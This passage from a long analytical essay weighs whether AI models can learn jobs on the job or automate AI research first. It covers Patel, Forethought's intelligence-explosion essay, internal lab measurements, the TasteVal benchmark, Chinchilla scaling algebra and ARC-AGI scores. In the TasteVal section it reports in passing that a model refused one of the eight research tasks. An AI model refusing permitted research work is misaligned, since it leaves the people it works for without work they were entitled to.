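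Mowshowitz's better point is that few firms will spend heavily on tailoring a model that a better one will soon replace. If progress stalled, a tailored model would stay useful for years, and the investment would start to make sense. Patel was assuming stalled progress when he guessed less than 25%, so that guess may be too low.

Some work can't be rehearsed. Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem in identical copies of the same software, but they can't all fight the same court case or election. The result may also take months or years, and no one can replay events to see which decision mattered. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold a more general version of this view. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes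 their "big world hypothesis" as the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

Mowshowitz wasn't sure that the saxophone example works, because a user can give a model hundreds of thousands of words, let it look up millions more, build it new tools, and restart it from the same state as often as necessary. He thought that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. A few paragraphs in Patel's style were enough to make the model useful for his essays, so Patel could begin every session with good examples. And a programmer who wants to protect an optimization can add a code comment explaining why it is there.

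Patel's editors probably couldn't list everything they have learned about his taste, but examples can convey some of what a list would miss. The saxophone analogy exaggerates the difficulty because none of the students can already play. A professional saxophonist who read a predecessor's notes on how a band likes its ballads would probably do well on her first night. Models start many office jobs more like the professional than like the students.

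Developers could also train models to keep better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding a model when its notes help on later tasks, including dissimilar tasks so that the model learns when to ignore its notes. The training would also penalize long notes so that they still fit in the context window. The author hadn't tried this and saw a risk that the notes would become too dense for people to read. Tests of memory systems are better evidence of how much notes can help than the saxophone analogy is.

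Even if all three premises are true, AI could still take over much of the work. Mowshowitz expects firms to build around what models can do instead of giving up when a model doesn't fit a job designed for a person. An accounting firm could make all its clients book deposits the same way, which would leave less local knowledge to learn. Patel's argument is about whether an AI can replace an employee without changes to the job, and many firms may never try to use AI that way.

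### What happens if models do learn

Patel doubts fixed models but expects more from models that learn, because their copies could pool their experience. One person can learn a few jobs in a lifetime. If a million copies worked in different jobs and combined what they learned, the result would be something like one worker with experience in all of them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he wrote that such a system might become a superintelligence quite rapidly, without any further improvement in its algorithms. Sutskever also thought very rapid economic growth was possible once many copies could learn jobs quickly, though he couldn't say how rapid.

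In December 2025, Patel thought companies would release something called continual learning within a year, but that the human-level version might take another five to ten years. He also expected diminishing returns from adding copies. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, while the millionth might see almost nothing new.

Having each user's model learn separately could also be expensive. A company serves a model efficiently by answering thousands of requests at once with the same parameters. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that the most efficient number of simultaneous requests for one large model is above 2,400, and that a personal version with only one user might need over 100 times as much computing per request. Large firms could send their own versions enough requests to run them efficiently, but a two-person accounting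 office probably couldn't, unless small additions to a shared model could hold what its version had learned. Learning on the job would therefore lose some of the savings from training one model for many uses.

The critics and their opponents disagree more about timing than about these effects. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he would give even odds for the end of 2028. He imagined a clumsy version arriving first, with developers adding a round of training on workplace data every week and later every day. His date was earlier mainly because he expected AIs to become superhuman programmers by about the start of 2028 and then speed up the research that continual learning still needed.

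## The case for automating AI research first

The third answer builds on an idea in Kokotajlo's forecast, that AIs will help invent the continual learning they lack. Breadth, speed and parallel copies would have to make up for weak generalization only in AI research, not in accounting, law or podcast editing. The automated researchers would then develop systems that learn as efficiently as people, and those systems could pick up other jobs roughly as new employees do.

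AI research is a convenient job to automate first. The company whose private procedures the model must learn also owns the model, which mostly removes the insurer's problem of teaching a model rules that nobody else uses. An AI company can study every failure, ask its own researchers what went wrong and build practice tasks to fix it. A program can also score the results of much of the work.

The most detailed recent defence of this answer is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. The essay divides the future into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up present methods until AIs match people at AI research. In the second, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, AIs improve AI software very quickly inside data centres while the stock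 of chips grows slowly. In the third, the resulting systems learn the jobs in the rest of the economy.

### Parity with weak generalization

Forethought applies the parity standard to a single AI company, comparing the research progress its AIs would make alone with the progress its human researchers would make using no AI developed after 2020. At parity, people and AIs together might make ten times as much progress as people alone, because each is good at things the other does badly. So research would speed up a lot around parity, well before AIs were better than people at everything.

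AIs at parity with human researchers would be far more numerous, faster and more knowledgeable. They would probably be weaker at generalizing and at learning from little data, since current models have those weaknesses. Forethought treats the two weaknesses as one, since both show up where data is scarce. If parity took another decade and a new kind of system arrived first, the AIs' strengths and weaknesses would be much harder to predict.

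In its first phase, then, the third answer depends on the first answer being right about AI research. Forethought concedes that a lack of data might delay this phase significantly. Developers have plenty of code to train on but much less material that shows good research judgment. If reinforcement learning continues to generalize poorly, they may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. That would still be much less work than doing the same for every occupation. At the earlier high-end price of $4.7 million per procedure, teaching 1,000 research procedures would cost $4.7 billion.

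### Trained models and learning algorithms

Forethought argues that a learning algorithm can work in many domains even if each network it trains generalizes badly. It is replying to the possible objection that a system designed on digital tasks in a data centre won't cope with a hospital or a restaurant. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered both games by applying the same learning algorithm to each. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images, audio and robot control. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine without training, but she could have become a doctor with the same brain. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, but they can also learn string theory.

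AI companies could also test directly whether a learning algorithm transfers to new kinds of task. They could develop it on code and mathematics, then try it on World of Warcraft, specialized accounting software or an old government computer system. An algorithm that worked across such different tasks would have a good chance of working outside the data centre too. By discarding algorithms that failed, companies could select for this kind of transfer, which evolution never did.

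The essay lists several ways to get an efficient learner. Researchers might improve how models train from scratch, though Forethought is unsure because nobody knows how much sample efficiency in training has risen. They might improve in-context learning by letting a model accumulate internal "thoughts" instead of a list of words, which would partly answer Byrnes's complaint that a model must interpret its own notes from scratch. Models might also learn more from each real example by generating practice material from it. If deep learning can't produce an efficient learner, many AIs could search for alternatives in parallel.

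The examples of transfer show only that a learning algorithm can succeed in a new field when data is plentiful. AlphaZero played millions of practice games against itself to learn each game, and Transformers need a great deal of data in every field where they work. The third answer depends on an algorithm that succeeds in new fields with little data, and the only example of that is the human brain. It is a good example, and Sutskever relied on it too, but it shows only that such an algorithm can exist, not how hard one is to find.

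### The paradigm tax

Weak generalization would also hurt AI research once AIs began to change the field. AIs would have reached parity by learning today's methods from millions of human-written posts, billions of lines of code and years' worth of practice tasks based on real software. They would then start inventing their own methods, some of which might be as important as mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each token, and others as important as the Transformer. They might also invent new programming languages and ways to organize research.

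People would have written nothing about the new methods. Because the AIs learn inefficiently, they would be worse at using these methods than the old ones, and might even fall back below parity. Forethought calls this drop in performance the "paradigm tax".

The AIs could write up each invention and add the write-up to the next model's training data, but a handful of papers wouldn't be enough for that model to understand the invention well. Current models understand the Transformer because their training data included countless tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways. The original paper was only a tiny part of that material. People also discover ideas well before they fully understand them. Physicists today, for example, understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917.

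AIs could write many varied texts about each invention, but this would use scarce computing power, and training models on AI-written text often works less well than training them on human text. A company could save that computing power by sticking to familiar methods, but it would then miss some of the best ideas, which would also slow progress.

Forethought describes a second slowdown, in improving the quality of training data. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on what people already know. For instance, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AIs are better than the best people, no expert can demonstrate how to improve further, so AIs would have to create better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or setting themselves harder problems. This is feasible, since reinforcement learning already produces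 some superhuman examples, but it takes more work than copying an expert.

The essay's estimate is that the two slowdowns together are unlikely to make the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgment, with no calculation behind it. The claim that progress would still accelerate has a clearer basis. Suppose the first big advance would take 12 months without these costs, and each later one three-quarters as long as the one before. The whole series would then take

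12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

If every advance took 50% longer, the first would take 18 months and the whole series 72 months, but each advance would still take a quarter less time than the one before.

This works only if the handicap stays about the same size. If it grew by a third with each advance, the steps would stop getting shorter, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. That could happen if the first AI inventions were variations on well-documented methods and later ones were less and less like anything already documented. The handicap could also shrink, because a better learner needs fewer examples of each new method. Forethought expects it to disappear once AI training is about as sample-efficient as human learning.

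Computing power may be a bigger obstacle than data. Some improvements in AI software pay off only when developers also train larger models on more data. Forethought writes that if software progress would be half as fast with a fixed amount of computing power, this could very plausibly prevent an accelerating explosion. The essay's estimate of the delay excludes this effect because the essay doesn't count it as a data problem.

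### From AI research to other jobs

In Forethought's view, AIs at the end of the second phase would learn at least as efficiently as people but have little experience of most jobs. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras, which would produce over 300 years of experience per occupation in four months. The AI would learn skills that only one employee has by following that employee around like an apprentice. The biologist's lab would no longer need a training pipeline for its slides, because the AI could learn from the few examples that a new assistant gets.

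Firms might refuse to share the data. AI suppliers now win business customers by promising never to train on their information, which may give a firm its edge over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to overcome this by paying a very high price, perhaps in their own shares, or by training a private version that works only for the firm that supplied the data. Distrust, resistance from employees, legal barriers and slowness could still prevent or delay these deals. But where competition is strong, a firm that refused would struggle to survive once a rival had accepted. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AIs would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

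That year would begin only after the first two phases, so we can't use it to predict when automation will arrive. A year also seems optimistic for work with slow results. Three hundred years of recordings from 1,000 lawyers amount to about four months from each, which would include very few long cases from beginning to end. An AI could learn how lawyers draft and negotiate, but it would seldom see which early decision won or lost a case. Public hospitals, schools and government offices also face less of the competitive pressure that the guess depends on.

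### Where would the fluid ability come from?

Greenblatt similarly expects AIs to exceed people at everything, including fluid ability, between three months and four years after they fully automate AI research. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who doubts that such systems are close, agreed that current models have more stored skill than fluid ability, but didn't see how automating AI research would get from one to the other. If the automated researchers still rely mostly on stored skill, why would they be better than human researchers at everything? Human researchers haven't yet found a way to build a fluid learner. If finding one requires a lot of fluid ability, AIs would need that ability before they could build one.

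Greenblatt replied that the argument only looks circular. He thought that much more research of roughly the present kind would probably produce human-level fluid ability, and that AIs would need some fluid ability to do that research, but not very much. He expected them to match somewhat weaker human engineers and scientists at handling new problems over a few months, on the tasks that matter for AI research.

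Pressed on how much weight each reason carried, Greenblatt gave a rough division and warned that it might change on reflection:

- Half came from extrapolating progress towards automating current AI research, including large speedups from partial automation.
- A quarter came from the expectation that armies of AIs able to do this research would find a way to human-level fluid ability.
- The remaining quarter came from extrapolating improvements in fluid ability itself.

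Greenblatt added that a much more pessimistic view of the last trend would probably make his early (25th-percentile) timeline at most two or three times longer. He then left the discussion, partly because he doubted that more argument would change his mind.

The largest of these reasons concerns when AIs will automate research. It doesn't show that automated research would lead to a better learner, so only the two smaller reasons support that step. Benson-Tilsen's objection applies directly to the reason about armies of AIs. If current research isn't heading towards a fluid learner, automating it would mostly produce more research of the same kind. Benson-Tilsen also expected human judgment to remain the main constraint even after AIs took over much of the routine work, with progress perhaps less than twice as fast as before.

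Another participant shared Greenblatt's view that most AI research is routine, with researchers listing 20 obvious things to try and then trying them. Even if AIs couldn't supply a crucial piece of deep thinking, they would take over the routine work and leave the best human researchers more time for that thinking. In that case, though, AIs couldn't do all the research alone.

The central disagreement is whether many ordinary improvements will produce a fluid learner or whether it will take an idea that ordinary research isn't approaching. Nobody can measure that yet, but it is easier to check how much of the ordinary research AIs can do.

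### Measurements inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours.

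The report also sorted the agents' output by type of research work. Every type had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This suggests that researchers were keeping most of the planning for themselves. The share doesn't measure how much planning is worth, because a short plan can matter a lot.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main results. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished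 models and serve them to users.

We would expect this gap if models do best on familiar patterns. Training runs tend to go wrong in recognizable ways, while serving code has to fit one company's own systems. The serving tasks may also just have been harder. The rising success rates don't measure ability alone, because researchers may have changed what they assign, as OpenAI warned. The figures understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks to avoid.

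One question in the November report comes close to a test of parity. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. At parity, a company would be willing to give up all its researchers. The answers therefore suggest that OpenAI was well short of parity, though still getting a lot from its agents. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion, saying that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

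The agents are not cheap substitutes for staff either. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $530,000 over 220 working days. That would pay for another highly skilled employee, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, more than three times the August figure.

Anthropic measures something closer to control over the work. Its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes tracking how much AI research AIs do. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the company's own figure for August. In February, the figure was below 1%. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that AI that leads makes more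 of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, than AI that collaborates with people.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led, so we can't conclude that Anthropic would keep 26% of its progress if its researchers left. The rise from almost nothing in six months is more informative than the 26% figure, if the rating standard stayed the same throughout.

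METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities, independently assessed Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so the public can't check most of the reasoning. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

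A doubling would be much more than the speedup Greenblatt estimated in the spring, when he thought AI tools made overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. If engineering takes up 35 to 45% of the time, as his figures implied, then by Amdahl's law even instant engineering would speed up progress by a factor of at most about 1.5 to 1.8. To double the pace, AIs would have to speed up other parts of research too, unless some of the increase came from more computing power or staff.

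Public models show a similar trend. In the November METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Testing research judgment

In spring 2026 Greenblatt thought AIs were at least several years from matching the research taste of top experts. By October a model had beaten experts at one part of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark sets the problem in advance and tests the other two abilities.

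The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, which include choosing data for training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment on a single H100 (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) and reports the results. The researcher then plans the next experiment, until the run has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. A hidden test set determines the final score.

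Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. They paid the experts to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and gave them the same coding AI and the same limits. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison.

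The main measure compares how much chip time an expert and a model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so its average covers the other seven. Scores for the same model often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score. Since December 2025 the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

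These results weaken Greenblatt's forecast for the part of taste that the benchmark covers. They also suggest how models make up for their weaknesses. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, at 53% more total cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain, but the estimate fits the first answer's prediction that models can use more thinking to make up for weaker judgment.

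The models still had poor research habits. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. The quality of the models' final results has also doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, while the models' efficiency has grown much faster.

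TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which is arguably the most valuable part of taste and the part Benson-Tilsen's objection concerns. Its tasks also give fast, clear feedback, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks to see how much this matters. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could also see the scoring method when they did the tasks, so the comparison with them puts the models at a disadvantage. If the drop is real, it equals about three months of progress at the recent pace.

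No model invented a new method either. An AI judge compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature and found that all of them tuned, combined or modified existing techniques. It also found nothing new in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' submissions all fell into the same categories, and only 8% modified an existing technique. Forty hours on one chip may give anyone little chance to invent something new. So the test doesn't show whether AIs could discover a new way of learning, or that they are less inventive than people.

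Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into two forecasting models and called the results naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's settings, the probability that better taste alone would make AI progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These results assume that AI models improve at choosing problems as fast as they improve at designing experiments, which nobody has measured.

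The other is an economic model of AI research, and its result depends heavily on how completely AIs replace people. In a fully automated lab, progress would sustain itself under most of the model's assumptions about the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took up more than about 30% of spending.

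## How far skills carry beyond the training data

All three answers start from the premise that models learn less from each example than people do and apply what they learn less widely. Estimates of this gap differ by several orders of magnitude, mostly because people disagree about what counts as data.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of training tokens to human words is about 50,000 at ten trillion tokens and 500,000 at a hundred trillion, so "close to a million" describes the top of his range.

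### What else people learn from

One objection is that evolution gave people the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold it. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. (At two bits per DNA letter, the genome is only about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point.) He suspects that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that each brain has to learn the rest from experience.

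A little prior knowledge can save a lot of data, though. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform video game so that players couldn't rely on familiar cues, for example by turning meaningful objects into plain blocks and using textures to hide which ladders worked. When the main visual cues were masked together, people needed more than 20 minutes to finish a game that normally took under two. Much of what looked like fast learning was therefore prior knowledge, but the experiment can't show how much of it was inherited and how much was learned in childhood.

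Another objection is that children learn from much more than words. Patel thinks sights and sounds would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still far below a model's. But the comparison depends heavily on how the data is counted. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits per second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before age 12, so the eyes would deliver over 2,000 trillion bits. A collection of 40 trillion tokens holds perhaps 160 trillion bits, at four bits per token. On this count the child has received more data than the model, although much of it is repetitive.

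Patel answers that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that the sheer volume of sensory data doesn't explain human learning.

Neither objection explains why models need so much data for each new skill after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Byrnes similarly argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, games and books, then learn to drive as well as a person from 30 hours of practice. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since the network has to fit in the car. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each.

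### Would a much larger model need less data?

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each one counts as a parameter, the brain is 20 times the size of a frontier model, which Patel puts at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from the same text, so size might explain some of the gap.

The Chinchilla experiments, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, make it possible to estimate how much. They trained over 400 language models and fitted the results to a formula:

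*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the loss added by having limited parameters and limited data.

Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less data. At the best split, the benefit of a small change in size exactly cancels the harm from the change in data:

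*a* × *A*/*N*^*a* = *b* × *B*/*D*^*b*

The parameter penalty is therefore *b*/*a* times the data penalty, and the two add up to

(1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*^*b*

Now let *N* grow without limit. The parameter penalty disappears, so the data penalty can rise to that whole amount without making the loss any worse. If *D*′ is the smaller dataset that is now enough, then

*B*/*D*′^*b* = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*^*b*

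*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

With the published values, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the answer is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data, while he thinks people need thousands to millions of times less.

The constants have needed some correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely. The unrounded exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, still give a saving of 8.5 times, and the re-estimated ones, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main Chinchilla results hold under three different interpretations of the models' sizes. By the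 same algebra, a model 20 times larger, about the size of a brain on Patel's figures, gives a saving of 4.5 times with the original exponents and 4.1 with the new ones.

The derivation assumes that the developer started from the best split between model size and data. Companies often train a smaller model on extra data because it is cheaper to run. Such a model has a relatively large parameter penalty, so it gains more from extra size. For a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of data, the limit rises from about 8 to about 29 with either set of exponents. This is a weakness in Patel's claim that other constants wouldn't matter, though the limit is still far below the thousands.

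A brain also gets far less data for its size than the Chinchilla models did. A person who hears 200 million words and has 100 trillion synapses gets two millionths of a word per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula already fitted badly for five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar computing power.

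Most importantly, the formula only describes how well a model predicts text. People are worse at this than language models, so we can't place a person on the curve. A small drop in loss may also bring a large improvement in some useful ability. The formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning, better algorithms or what a model learns from its prompt. The calculation is good evidence that making current models bigger won't close the gap in training data, but it doesn't measure the gap in useful skills.

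### Comparing adults with pretrained models

It may be fairer to compare a pretrained model with an educated adult than with a newborn. After reading the manual for an unfamiliar programming library once, the model can often write working code. It can also pick up a new notation from a single example, or follow a company's coding conventions within a session. For small, well-described skills, the model learns almost as well as the adult, or even better.

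This suggests that pretraining gives models an ability to learn as well as knowledge of facts. It doesn't settle Patel's complaint about each new skill, because developers still pay hundreds of experts when they want a model to do something reliably. How far the ability to learn extends depends on whether skills transfer between fields and whether models can combine them.

### Does practice in one field help in others?

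Amodei and Douglas expect reinforcement learning on many tasks to produce general skill. Huan and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They compared more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models on tests of mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that had become good at mathematics had gained little in the other areas.

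How well skills transferred seemed to depend a lot on the training method. The researchers trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, whereas the gains from reinforcement learning carried over well. So poor transfer in older models may partly reflect how developers trained them.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, also from 2025, Cheng, Hao and colleagues examined where the transfer stops, using 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on other fields. For logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they needed training in the field itself to improve much. The researchers linked this difference to pretraining data, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and science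 but less of the other three.

If that explanation is right, reinforcement learning mostly helps a model use what it has already read about. That is encouraging for automating common office work, which people have written about at length, but less so for automating one firm's private procedures.

Some training helps with very different kinds of data. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on grids of cells before training it on any text. The cells changed according to hidden rules, with a different rule for each sequence, so the model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. Ordinary training on text, mathematics or code then went about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Starting with 160 million tokens of this grid data worked better than starting with ten times as much web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, which relate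 each token to earlier ones. The model had apparently learned something general about finding rules. The gain is tiny compared with a 100,000-fold data gap, but it is hard to explain if networks only store patterns from the field they train on.

### Combining skills

Yuan and colleagues ran an unusually clean test of skill integration in 2025. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict what each one does. They wanted to know whether the model could then work out *g*(*f*(*x*)), the result of applying one function and then another, for pairs it hadn't practised.

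Reinforcement learning on some combinations of functions taught the model to handle new ones, including chains longer than any in training. Practising single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did imitating correct answers to the same combination problems. The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. So developers may be able to teach a model to combine skills without giving it examples of all 166 million triples of 1,000 skills, at least when the problem makes clear which skills to use and in what order.

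*OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, uses mathematics problems to test three kinds of generalization. After fine-tuning, Qwen models improved notably on harder versions of familiar problems. They improved only a little on problems that required them to combine skills they had learned separately, and hardly at all on problems that called for an unconventional approach.

Roughly, one result concerns following known steps, and the other concerns noticing that a detail matters, such as a lease clause that changes the depreciation. Someone who already knows that the clause matters can do the rest in steps. Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the difference between the kinds of task is more informative than how badly the models did.

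### Puzzles designed to be new

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to try to measure this ability directly. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples made of coloured grids, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need very little knowledge of the world, so a model can't do well just by having read more than anyone else.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 75% on the original version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, at around $200 per puzzle. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, then made a harder version, keeping only test puzzles that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that no system scored above 3% on the new version in mid-May 2025, and scores that low were probably noise.

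By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had recorded scores of 37.6% at $2.20 per task and 54% at $30 per task on its puzzles. GPT-5.5, which later led the field, cost $1.87 per task. People can solve many of the puzzles at a glance, but GPT-5.5 produced about 40,000 to 60,000 tokens of reasoning for each one. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%.

High scores on puzzles in a published format might still come from practice with similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from January, argued that AI reasoning was still limited by what models already knew. ARC Prize had also noticed that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' usual colours even though its input contained only numbers. The model had evidently seen puzzles of this type before, though perhaps not the ones in the test.

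ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. People can solve every game. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions the player uses on each level compared with a human baseline.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in July. According to The Decoder, the official test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept that reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

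ARC Prize has since reported results both ways. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while a provider adapter also preserves its internal reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for that model, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives them for two others:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
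|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2%. That setup makes it easier to compare companies, but the adapter, which keeps a model's reasoning between moves, is probably fairer for comparisons with people, who don't forget theirs. Keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the game, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the test software for Astra's higher score.

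ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in a test of unfamiliar games. In this test, at least, the model learned from less experience than people did. It turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of play, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat what they have stored.

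However, the score doesn't count how much thinking goes into each action. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. More thinking saved money in the standard setup. The highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% for $26,098, while the medium setting scored 38.6% and cost $48,090 because it used more actions. Computing power can substitute for experience where an AI can think for longer before it acts. This supports the first answer for any job where experience is scarce and there is time to think.

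The results are also a reason not to read too much into any one test. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 grids but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on the grids, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on the games. Differences in setup may explain some of this, but a customer comparing only the grid scores would have learned almost nothing about how well each model handles an unfamiliar game.

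We also can't tell how much the best models had practised on similar games. Keeping the test games hidden stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still build thousands of games in the same style. Even the hardest of these games is self-contained and responds immediately, whereas a new accountant might wait months to find out that she misunderstood what a client wanted.

### How much work lies outside the training data

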